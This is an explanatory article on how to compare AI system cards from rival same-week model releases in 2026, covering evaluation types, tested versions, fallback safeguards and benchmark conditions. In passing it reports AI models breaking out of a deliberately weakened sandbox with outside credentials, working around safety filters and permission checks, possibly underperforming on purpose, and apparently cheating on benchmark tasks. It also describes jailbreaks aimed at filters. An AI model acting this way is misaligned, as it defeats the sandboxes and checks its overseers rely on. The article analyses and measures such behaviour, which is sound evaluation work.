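# Comparing the safety results of AI models released in the same week

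## Same-week releases and the documents that come with them

When a company releases a large AI model, it usually also publishes a long document, called a system card or model card, that describes how the company tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. Anyone who wants to know whether one company's model is safer than another's will probably start by comparing the two models' cards. These comparisons became routine in 2026, because the leading developers now tend to release their strongest models within days of each other.

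November 2026 was an unusually crowded month for model releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon a day later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. At least three similar clusters had occurred earlier in the year.

| Cluster (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
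|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | | |
| 1–3 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 Sept) | GPT-6 Astra (3 Sept) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (same week) | Muse Spark 1.3 (same week) |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (probable) | | |
| 9–18 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 Nov) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 Nov) | Gemini 4 Carbon (10 Nov), Gemini 4 Neon (18 Nov) | |

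Some of these dates are better sourced than others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. Google's November dates come from TecAdmin (2026), a technical blog that says it took every date from the vendors' own pages. For September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has 1 September on its cover, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra appeared on 3 September. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, place the Google and Meta releases in the same week but don't give the days. On 22 September, Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, reported launches by both companies. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card the same day,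 so those were very likely the models it launched.

The term "same week" is used loosely. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 held the top score on a coding test for about twenty minutes before GPT-5.3-Codex passed it, whereas Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were released eight days apart. Even in eight days, a comparison can go out of date. On launch day, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, described the new Claude models as Anthropic's answer to GPT-6 Astra and reported that they were priced 20% lower. By 17 November, OpenAI was selling a newer Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2.

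### What a system card contains

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a fair specimen of the longest type. Fable and Mythos are one model sold in two configurations: Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and goes to vetted organisations. The card runs to more than 200 pages, and Anthropic divides its tests into seven areas:

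- **Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations** (31 pages). The policy is Anthropic's own set of rules for catastrophic risks. These tests ask whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and how far it could speed up AI research.
- **Cyber** (14 pages): how well the model finds and exploits security flaws, and how well the safeguards hold.
- **Safeguards and harmlessness** (18 pages): responses to harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias.
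- **Agentic safety** (13 pages): what happens when the model operates software by itself, including its resistance to prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read.
- **Alignment** (49 pages): whether the model behaves as its developer intends, for instance whether it deceives users or ignores limits they set.
- **Model welfare** (27 pages): how the model appears to regard its own circumstances.
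- **Capabilities** (40 pages): coding, mathematics, science, office work and so on.

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. Outside groups, including METR, which measures what AI models can do, ran some of the rest. The figures for rival models mostly come from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, although in some cases Anthropic tested the rival model too. So a table that compares a new Claude model with a GPT model may well use numbers that the two companies obtained separately.

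OpenAI instead organizes the GPT-6.2 card around its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The card has a chapter on each of three tracked dangers (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and a long discussion of safeguards.

Cards also change after publication. On 22 September, nineteen days after launch, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The same day, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Some models don't get their own card. GPT-6.1 Terra appears only as an addendum to the Astra card in the list on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

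The length of these documents is also a problem. For a project at the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take roughly 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The documents they class as system cards average about 30,700 words, with Anthropic's the longest.

Their more important finding is that the cards serve very different purposes. Some developers fill a card mainly with capability scores, while others give much more room to safety tests or to the reasons for a release decision. The number of measurements ranges from a handful to dozens. Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the first Grok model to come with extensive documentation of this kind. Two companies can publish long tables in the same week with very few tests in common, and they may have run those shared tests under different conditions. Coverage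 by outside readers is also uneven. By the end of November, the index in Free Systems' *Model Cards* had grown to 28 models, including nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic and only two from Google, but it had none released after September.

Developer-specific tests can still be useful. Campsie and colleagues point out that a company often writes a new test because the old ones no longer capture the risk it cares about. However, someone comparing models gets more evidence about each one but less about how they differ.

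### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A percentage in a system card can measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its protections work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) includes figures on all three.

A **capability evaluation** measures what a model can do when it tries, including dangerous things. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 already published security vulnerabilities, and the model rediscovered 89.6% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%. The gap is 8.3 percentage points, and Anthropic's figure of 10.2% is the relative increase. Whether a higher score is good news depends on who has the model, because the same skill helps companies repair their software and intruders break into it. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest cybersecurity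 level in its framework, because of a more advanced form of much the same skill.

A **propensity evaluation** measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. The models could solve most of the tasks only by getting out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. A model that can't find a way out would also have a low rate, but Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is its best model at finding security holes, so the drop is more informative than it would be in a weak model. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to say it suspected a test, which is a reason for caution about the result.

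Such a percentage doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Mythos 5.1 left the weakened sandbox in about a fifth of scenarios. When Anthropic monitored the same model in its own offices, it found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The behaviours differ, and the first figure counts whole scenarios while the second counts single outputs. But most of the gap is probably due to the design of the test, which gives the model an opportunity to misbehave nearly every time.

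A **safeguard evaluation** measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop people from misusing a model after its release. Testers typically try to write a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past these protections. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. This is weak evidence about safety, because the filter could be blocking fewer harmless requests or letting more harmful ones through. Anthropic says the protections are as robust as before, but checking that claim requires a separate test in which people attack the filter. Secondhand accounts also differ on what the figure measures. Help Net Security gives the 55% for all blocks, while TecAdmin gives it for blocks on legitimate requests, which would be much more reassuring.

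Strength in one of these respects doesn't make up for weakness in another. A model that is very good at hacking and has a mild disposition but poor filters is dangerous in the hands of a criminal. If a model has excellent filters but a bad disposition, the danger comes from its own conduct while it works for an honest user. Two readers can reach opposite verdicts from the same two cards because one looked at the hacking scores and the other at the sandbox.

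### Safer than what?

People who say that a new model is "safer" may mean any of the following:

- It is safer than a competitor's model.
- It is safer than the model it replaces.
- Its risk is low enough to be acceptable.

These claims are independent of one another. Suppose two companies run the same 1,000 tasks and count how often a model exceeds the permissions a user gave it. Company A's new model does so in 40 tasks, up from 20 for its old model. Company B's new model does so in 60, down from 90. A's new model does better than B's, but A's rate has doubled while B's has fallen by a third. If an operator can tolerate 10 such events in 1,000 tasks, neither new model is acceptable. If the operator can tolerate 50, only A's new model is acceptable, even though it did worse than the model it replaced.

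In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that an automated audit of the model's behaviour found it slightly worse on overall misalignment than Claude Opus 5, released in July, and better than Mythos 5, released in June. In the same card, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, which it now called "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, not to the audit score. The audit's comparisons with other Claude models don't establish how Mythos 5.1 compares with GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days later.

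Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Ranking two competitors requires running the same test on both in the same way, which system cards seldom do. They are best at comparing a model with its predecessor, because one company can run the same test on its whole line of models. The fall from 39% to 21% to 3.1% in the sandbox test is about as clear as such evidence gets. But the company still chooses which predecessor to use. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main baseline because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. For Mythos 5.1, whether the headline result is a decline or an improvement depends on whether the baseline is Opus 5 or Mythos 5.

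Acceptability is the hardest of the three to judge from a card because it depends on a limit that someone must set before the results come in. In his commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz complains that this limit is often missing. He agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but asks what score would have counted as crossing it. He also saw "noticeable slippage" on some measures of harmlessness, which is consistent with his tentative acceptance that the risk from misalignment was low. On automated AI research, he thinks Anthropic got the threshold decision wrong.

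Anthropic argues that each new model is acceptable by presenting a set of changes to its case for the last one. Mowshowitz likes this format and accepts the conclusion for now, but he also fears that the format will keep an argument in use too long because each small change is dismissed. Small increases can add up without any single one looking alarming. If a model misbehaves in 2% of cases and each successor is worse by a fifth, the rate passes 4% after four releases. Anthropic released three models in the Mythos line between June and November.

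## Which version of the model was tested, and with which safeguards

A name like "Mythos 5.2" can refer to several pieces of software. Developers save copies of a model during training, build special versions for testing, and put filters around the finished model before they sell it. Scores from all of these can appear under one name, so anyone comparing two system cards needs to know which version each developer tested.

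| Version | What it is | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | A copy that the developer saved before training ended | Roughly what to expect from the finished model, while there is still time to change plans |
| Final trained model | The finished model, on tasks it has no reason to refuse | Its ordinary skills and habits |
| Helpful-only model | A version with little or no training to refuse | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals |
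| Final model with its refusals | The finished model, on harmful requests, with no filters around it | How much protection comes from training alone |
| Deployed product | The finished model plus its standing instructions, filters and monitoring | What a customer, or a criminal with an account, can get from it |

Anthropic says in its September card that results come from the final snapshot of Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 unless it specifies otherwise. It notes in each section which model it evaluated. Its outside testers also received other versions, some trained to avoid harmful answers and some not.

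Tests of an early version can overstate or understate the released model's abilities, because later training may add or remove skills. Mowshowitz points out that the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested before release was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released. Anthropic says it deliberately limited gains in some research skills during training, such as improving the design of language models. METR's result still gives a rough upper limit on the released model's ability to do AI research. METR thought it unlikely that the early version could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, so the weaker released model probably can't either. But the result is a poor basis for ranking Mythos 5.2 against a rival's finished model.

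Developers sometimes pool versions as well. Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had refused or deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capabilities. It sampled 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only version, according to the card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Pooling is reasonable for checking whether the tests worked, but it wouldn't give the released model's refusal rate, since the helpful-only version's training made it refuse less.

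### Why capability and misuse need different versions

Suppose testers give a model 100 questions about dangerous chemistry. It refuses 60, answers 40 and gets 30 of those right. If the graders count a refusal as a wrong answer, the model scores 30%, although it was right on three-quarters of the questions it attempted. That score doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or withholds it. The difference matters because an attacker may get past the refusals with a jailbreak, or by stealing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and retraining it to comply. A test of dangerous capability should therefore use a version that rarely refuses.

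To measure the risk of misuse, testers need the deployed product, because a criminal with an ordinary account has to get past its refusals, filters and monitoring. Testers can learn almost nothing from a helpful-only score about how often that works. Anthropic measured the hacking skills of Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and cheap model, with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In four of 410 runs, Haiku used known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, to run arbitrary code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) cautions that such results don't necessarily reflect what users can do under the normal safeguards.

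"Without safeguards" is ambiguous. Anthropic describes the helpful-only version of its September model as having no safeguards, and at one point describes Mythos 5.1 the same way. But Mythos 5.1 lacked only some of the filters that surround Fable. It kept its training to refuse, and it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models did. A score labeled "without safeguards" could come from either kind of model, and the two could score very differently on a harmful task.

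The deployed product also varies. On the claude.ai website, Anthropic puts a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) in front of every conversation. A developer who connects to the model through the API, the interface for other people's software, may not use one. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both handled harmful requests better with the website's system prompt. When Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 through the API without a system prompt, it did worse than its predecessor on long conversations about weapons.

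### The argument for publishing both results

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, written for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, that companies should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. They reasoned that if a company publishes only the result with safeguards, a model may look safe only because it's too weak to be dangerous, and nobody learns whether the same safeguards would hold for a stronger successor. The safeguards may also look strong while nobody knows how much harm would follow if they failed. If the company publishes only the result without safeguards, readers know how much harm the model could do but not how well the safeguards would prevent it.

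They illustrated this with four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability with WMDP-Chem, a set of weapons-related chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on WMDP-Chem | Compliance with dangerous requests |
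|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 have similar knowledge scores, and o1's compliance score is similar to those of the Claude and Gemini models. Readers need both columns to see that only GPT-4o is both knowledgeable and compliant. Bowen and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the cut-offs they used to sort the models (60% accuracy and 20% compliance) were arbitrary.

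One objection is that detailed scores for dangerous skills might help people who want to cause harm. The proposal partly allows for this. Under it, companies should at least disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance, and should consider releasing raw scores as a further step. Government institutes would also get access to the versions without safeguards, under strict security, so that someone outside the company can check the claim. I would add that a pair of results is only as informative as the attacks used to test the safeguards, since a low compliance rate on plain requests doesn't show that the safeguards would survive a determined attacker.

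The findings on individual companies date from July 2025 and concern models that are now old. By then, OpenAI had reported both kinds of result for o1 but not yet for o3. Anthropic had reported capability for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but had not defined the term or reported results for the safeguards. Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 gave only results with safeguards. Meta published one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, Alibaba published basic tests with safeguards, and DeepSeek published no safety tests for R1.

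The criticism of Anthropic no longer holds as written. Its September 2026 card pairs capability tests with attacks on the cybersecurity safeguards by its own staff and outsiders. For one test in the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic measured what a helpful-only version could do and also found that the fully trained model refused. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card also covers both capabilities and safeguards. Google's practice with Gemini 1.5 doesn't show what it does for Gemini 4, several generations later. A narrower gap remains at Anthropic, which still runs many misuse tests on the final model without the filters that customers face. Those results show neither the model's full capabilities nor the full effect of its safeguards.

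### Fable, Mythos and the fallback models

Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so any difference between them comes from the safeguards. When someone sends a request to Fable 5.2, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks it for high-risk cybersecurity or biology content. If the classifier finds nothing, Fable answers. Otherwise, in most Claude applications, an older and less capable model answers, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Claude Opus 4.8 handles the cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 handles the biology requests.

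Not every user gets a fallback model when a request is flagged. *Behold Mythos!*, a June article from DeepLearning.AI, explained that customers could set Fable 5 either to refuse a flagged request or to hand it to Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that API customers must configure the fallback for Fable 5.2 themselves. Testers running the same questions on the same model could therefore get different scores depending on whether they use the website or the API.

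The size of the effect depends on how many tasks the classifier flags. If it flags a share *p* of them, the score is

score = (1 − *p*) × *M* + *p* × *F*

where *M* is the main model's success rate on the tasks that get through and *F* is the fallback model's success rate on the flagged ones. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the classifier flags 20, the main model solves 80% of whatever it receives, and the fallback solves half of the flagged tasks. The product scores 64 + 10 = 74%. With refusals in place of the fallback it scores 64%, and with the classifier off it scores 80%. All three figures describe the same weights.

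A copy of Anthropic's June card, *claude fable 5*, describes the same pattern, with Fable 5 performing like Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger and like Opus 4.8 where they do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* puts the trigger rate at under 5% of sessions on average, but tests of science or hacking aren't average sessions. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the Opus 5 card, notes that the trigger rate for Claude's classifiers on one test, FrontierBench, fell from 42% to 5%, while those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered there. At 42%, a large part of a "Claude" score comes from the fallback model. Such a score is still fair to use when comparing products, because customers get the same mixture, but it's a poor basis for comparing the models themselves.

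Fallbacks also complicate comparisons over time. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by computer, up from 52.6% for Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% between the two versions and biology blocks by about 40%, so some of the gain could come from fewer interruptions. I doubt that this explains much of it, but Anthropic's table has no Mythos 5.1 score for this test, so a reader can't separate the effect of fewer interruptions from improvement in the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, only 0.7 points above Fable 5.2, so the safeguards apparently lowered the new model's score very little.

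Safeguards can also change after launch. Anthropic says in a changelog to the June card that it changed the safeguards against using Fable 5 to build cutting-edge AI, so that they now trigger a fallback to an Opus model. A product-level score from before such a change may not apply to the product afterwards.

The results table for Fable 5.2 combines several of these states. Anthropic says its Fable and Opus scores were measured with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise. But for two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, the Fable 5.2 column contains scores for Mythos 5.2, and the Opus 5.5 column contains scores "without safeguards". The 89.6% on rediscovering known vulnerabilities is one of the Mythos scores, so an ordinary Fable customer would probably do somewhat worse. The gap may be small for finding bugs, because Anthropic has let all users search source code for vulnerabilities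 since Fable 5.1. It would probably be larger for writing attacks, which Fable's classifiers block.

For CyScenarioBench, one of the cybersecurity tests, the table also includes a competitor's model, listed as GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61% compared with 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. This comparison wouldn't be fair even if both models had been tested with the same safeguards, because a note under the table says that each company's scores come from different tasks.

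### Reading the Claude Opus 5.5 card

Two results in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 are easy to misread because Anthropic ran the tests without the extra safeguards that it applies in production. When the model wrote software or operated a computer by itself, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

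This is a weakness in the model's own refusals, but it doesn't show that the Opus 5.5 product is the easiest to misuse. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, so a criminal who asks for malware would often not reach Opus 5.5. The result matters more for requests that the filters miss and for security professionals whose access comes with looser filters.

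Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of harmful requests in the computer-use test, more than Opus 5.5 did. But Help Net Security describes Haiku 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards as somewhat lighter than those on Anthropic's other recent models, so a customer could find either Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5 stricter, depending on the request.

The other result comes from a test in which the model runs a covert influence campaign on simulated social media while moderators and opponents try to stop it. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, the company used a helpful-only model for that card to measure raw capability rather than the safeguards. It did the same for Opus 5.5, whose helpful-only version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. This result ranks the models by capability and doesn't show that a claude.ai customer can run such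 a campaign.

Now suppose a rival reports that its product, filters included, blocks 90% of malicious coding requests. Most of the Claude figures in this section can't fairly stand beside that kind of number:

| Figure | Version behind it | Comparable with a rival's product-level figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, refusal of malicious requests | Final model, no production safeguards | No |
| Opus 5.5, influence campaigns | Helpful-only model | No, only with another helpful-only result on the same test |
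| Haiku 5.5, 99.71% harmless responses | Final model with nearly the website's system prompt, but no live filters or monitoring | Only roughly |
| Mythos 5.2, 89.6% on known vulnerabilities | Same weights as Fable, looser safeguards | No |
| Fable 5.2, 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science | Safeguards on | Yes, if the rival ran the same test in the same way |

A mismatched comparison can still be informative in one direction. If a bare model refused 95% of the requests and the rival's complete product blocked 90%, the bare model's maker would probably have the safer product, because filters should rarely make a model easier to misuse. If the bare model refused only 80%, the comparison wouldn't show which product was safer, since the model's filters might stop most of the rest. A filter could still make misuse easier by sending Opus 4.8 a request that Opus 5.5 would have refused, since Opus 4.8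 might answer it.

### How safeguards can reverse a ranking

Safeguards can erase a difference between two models. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reported that the model beat Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but that the two were comparable with safeguards on. With a larger difference in the quality of the filters, the order can flip. In this invented example, testers ask two models for help with the same 100 cyberattacks and count the attacks for which each gives working help:

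| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 5 |
| Model B | 60 | 15 |

Model A is more dangerous than Model B if a thief steals the weights, but B is more dangerous in the hands of a criminal with an ordinary account, because its safeguards stop only 45 of 60 attacks while A's stop 75 of 80. If A's developer published only the result without safeguards and B's published only the result with them, A would look more than five times as dangerous as B. If they did the opposite, B would look twelve times as dangerous as A.

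## How test conditions change a score

Two developers can test matching versions of their models with matching safeguards and still get scores that can't be compared, because they run the tests differently. Each developer chooses the software around the model, how long the model may reason, how much to spend, how many tries to allow, which tasks to count and how to mark the answers. The same choice can affect capability and safety scores differently. In the table below, a safety score is a failure rate, such as the share of attacks that succeed, so higher is worse.

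| Condition | Capability score | Safety score (failure rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Better harness | Rises, sometimes by tens of points | Rises if the harness gives the model more power, falls if it adds checks |
| More reasoning effort | Usually rises | No fixed direction |
| Bigger token or money budget | Rises until the model stops making progress | Usually rises, because a longer run has more chances to go wrong |
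| More attempts | Rises if one success is enough, falls if every attempt must succeed | Rises if one failure is enough |
| Different tasks | Rises without the hard tasks, falls without the familiar ones | Falls without the riskiest scenarios |
| More lenient grader | Rises | Falls, because the grader overlooks some harm |

### The harness

A language model only produces text. The harness is the software that runs the model's commands, sends back the results and controls what stays in the model's input once the record of its work grows long.

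The clearest case of a harness changing a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar, abstract environments. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026: 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The Standard run used the maximum reasoning effort and cost $26,098, while the adapter run used a lower setting and cost $18,817. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. So the choice of harness affected the score more than whether reasoning effort was set to maximum or none.

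Both scores are genuine, but they measure different things. The 62.7% is better for comparison with a competitor's score because rival developers can't use the adapter, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The 99.9% is closer to what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's own tools. The Next Web found that people were comparing the 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. That comparison mixes improvement in the model with improvement in the software around it.

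A harness can also change the gap between two models. Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's results for the November models, which can stand beside the September ones:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |

The three models look nearly identical on the adapter because their scores have no room left to rise. On the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 15.4 points higher than GPT-6.2 Sol and 7.6 points higher than its predecessor.

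The harness sometimes makes little difference to a score. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reproduces the leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments. The leaderboard lists MiniMax M3.1 Flash twice, once in OpenAI's Codex harness and once in Anthropic's Claude Code. The model completed 29.5% of the tasks in both, and its scores with partial credit were 58.9% and 57.9%. A difference in harness is therefore a reason to look for results from the same harness before trusting a gap between two models, but it doesn't prove that the gap is false.

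Results in a single table can also come from different harnesses. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tests models on 46 long tasks that they perform by typing commands. It ran sixteen of its seventeen models in a harness called Terminus-2 but ran GPT-5.3 in Codex. The GPT-5.3 result therefore depends partly on Codex, which makes its rank among the other models less certain.

The harness used in a safety test largely determines what a model can do wrong. A model with a command line and a file of passwords can break rules that a model in a chat window can't. If the harness requires a person to approve each risky command, a low rate of unauthorized actions may result more from the approval step than from the model's disposition. Two developers using different harnesses could therefore get very different rates from the same model.

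### Effort and budget

Most developers let customers choose how much a model reasons before it answers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with a score of 65. According to Mowshowitz, Fable leads only at its "max" setting. At "xhigh", which he considers more reasonable, it ties with its leading rivals at 62. The claim that Fable leads the index is therefore false at a setting many customers might prefer.

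Comparing both models at "max" wouldn't be fully fair, because each company defines its own settings, and "max" at one company may allow several times as much reasoning as "max" at another. A plot of score against cost is usually fairer, since it shows how each model scores at the same cost.

An extra setting can also account for a narrow win. In late 2025, OpenAI published FrontierScience, a set of science questions, and tested all the reasoning models at "high" effort, but it also tested its own GPT-5.2 at "xhigh". The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad questions and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. GPT-5.2's score ranged from 67.5% at low effort to 77% at the highest, so the extra setting could easily be worth more than the one-point lead. More effort doesn't always help,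 though. OpenAI's o3 did slightly worse on the research questions at high effort than at medium, which the company called surprising and didn't explain.

The highest practical reasoning setting is the right one for testing dangerous capabilities, because a determined attacker can pay for it. For testing a model's propensity to misbehave, the settings that customers use matter more, and a result at one setting may not hold at another. Extra reasoning might help a model notice that an action would exceed its permissions, but it might also help the model find a way around them. If a developer reports a misconduct rate at only one setting, readers can't tell what the rate is at the others.

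A limit on the number of steps can also lower a score. OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test described on Snorkel AI's site, reports accuracy at 500 steps. It counts a model that would have finished at step 600 as having failed, even though a user willing to wait would have got the result.

A longer run also gives a model more chances to misbehave. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, independent of the other steps, it has about a 5% chance of breaking at least one rule in a run of 50 steps and a 39% chance in a run of 500. A developer that tests with short runs could therefore report a much lower rate for an equally unreliable model. A model that gives up early would look safer for the same reason. Readers need to know how long the runs were as well as the share in which the model broke a rule.

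### Which tasks count

A benchmark's questions can change while its name stays the same. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduced more than 1,000 tasks. On its hardest tier, the models of the time fully completed less than 1% of tasks on average. On the 122 public tasks of version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9%. Some of that difference comes from newer models, but much of it probably comes from the different selection of tasks. The benchmark's organizers plan to replace part of the public set about every six months, so scores from different versions won't be directly comparable.

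OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on this test by 5.5 points, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that the conditions differed. Astra ran at its xhigh setting and Fable at its maximum setting. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Both scores include partial credit.

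Could the nine missing tasks explain Astra's lead? Let *F* be Fable's average on the 113 tasks and *x* the average it would have got on the other nine. Its average over all 122 would be

(113*F* + 9*x*) / 122

which is higher than *F* by 9(*x* − *F*)/122. To gain 5.5 points, Fable would need *x* − *F* to be 5.5 × 122/9, or about 74.6 points. Since *x* can't exceed 100%, this is possible only if *F* is below about 25%.

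Fable's average was almost certainly far higher than that. Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard doesn't include either new model, but it lists GPT-6 Astra at 73.1%. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI used that score as its baseline, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 78.3% and Fable about 72.8%. Fable would then have 74.8% with perfect marks on all nine tasks, 3.5 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and 67.4% with zero on all nine, almost 11 points behind.

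Scoring both models on only the 113 shared tasks would fix this. Astra's lead there could be larger or smaller than 5.5 points, depending on how it did on the other nine, but by the same algebra, the models could tie only if *F* is below about 25%. This calculation does not test whether the lead could be due to chance.

Someone comparing products rather than models might still prefer a score on all 122 tasks, with the fallback model's answers included.

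The claim about cost is weaker. The two models have the same standard price per token, so a twentyfold difference in cost must come mainly from the number of tokens used, although discounts on reused input may contribute. Fable was running at max, the setting that uses the most tokens. Mowshowitz calls this chart the most extreme of OpenAI's selection and assumes there was no good reason to run Fable at max. At xhigh, Fable would probably have cost much less and perhaps scored a little lower. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a customer would save by switching from Fable at an ordinary setting.

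OpenAI also calls its result a new high. On the same estimate, Astra's 78.3% is only about one point above Gemini 4 Carbon's 77.4%, which came from a different harness and a setting called "high". The launch post compares Astra only with Fable, which is less informative than the close result with Gemini.

Leaving out familiar tasks can change a score much more than leaving out nine of 122 tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, but 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. The source is weak, but the result is plausible because models may have been trained on text about old vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2's score of 89.6% on published vulnerabilities may be inflated for the same reason. A rival could score much lower on unpublished vulnerabilities and still be no worse at finding new flaws.

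Benchmark organizers may also remove tasks after a model has cheated on them. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* includes a note, apparently attached to Claude Opus 5.5's result on the coding test Senior SWE-bench, that five tasks no longer count. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.5 points on that test. If the organizers removed the five tasks from only one model's score, the two scores are again based on different numbers of tasks.

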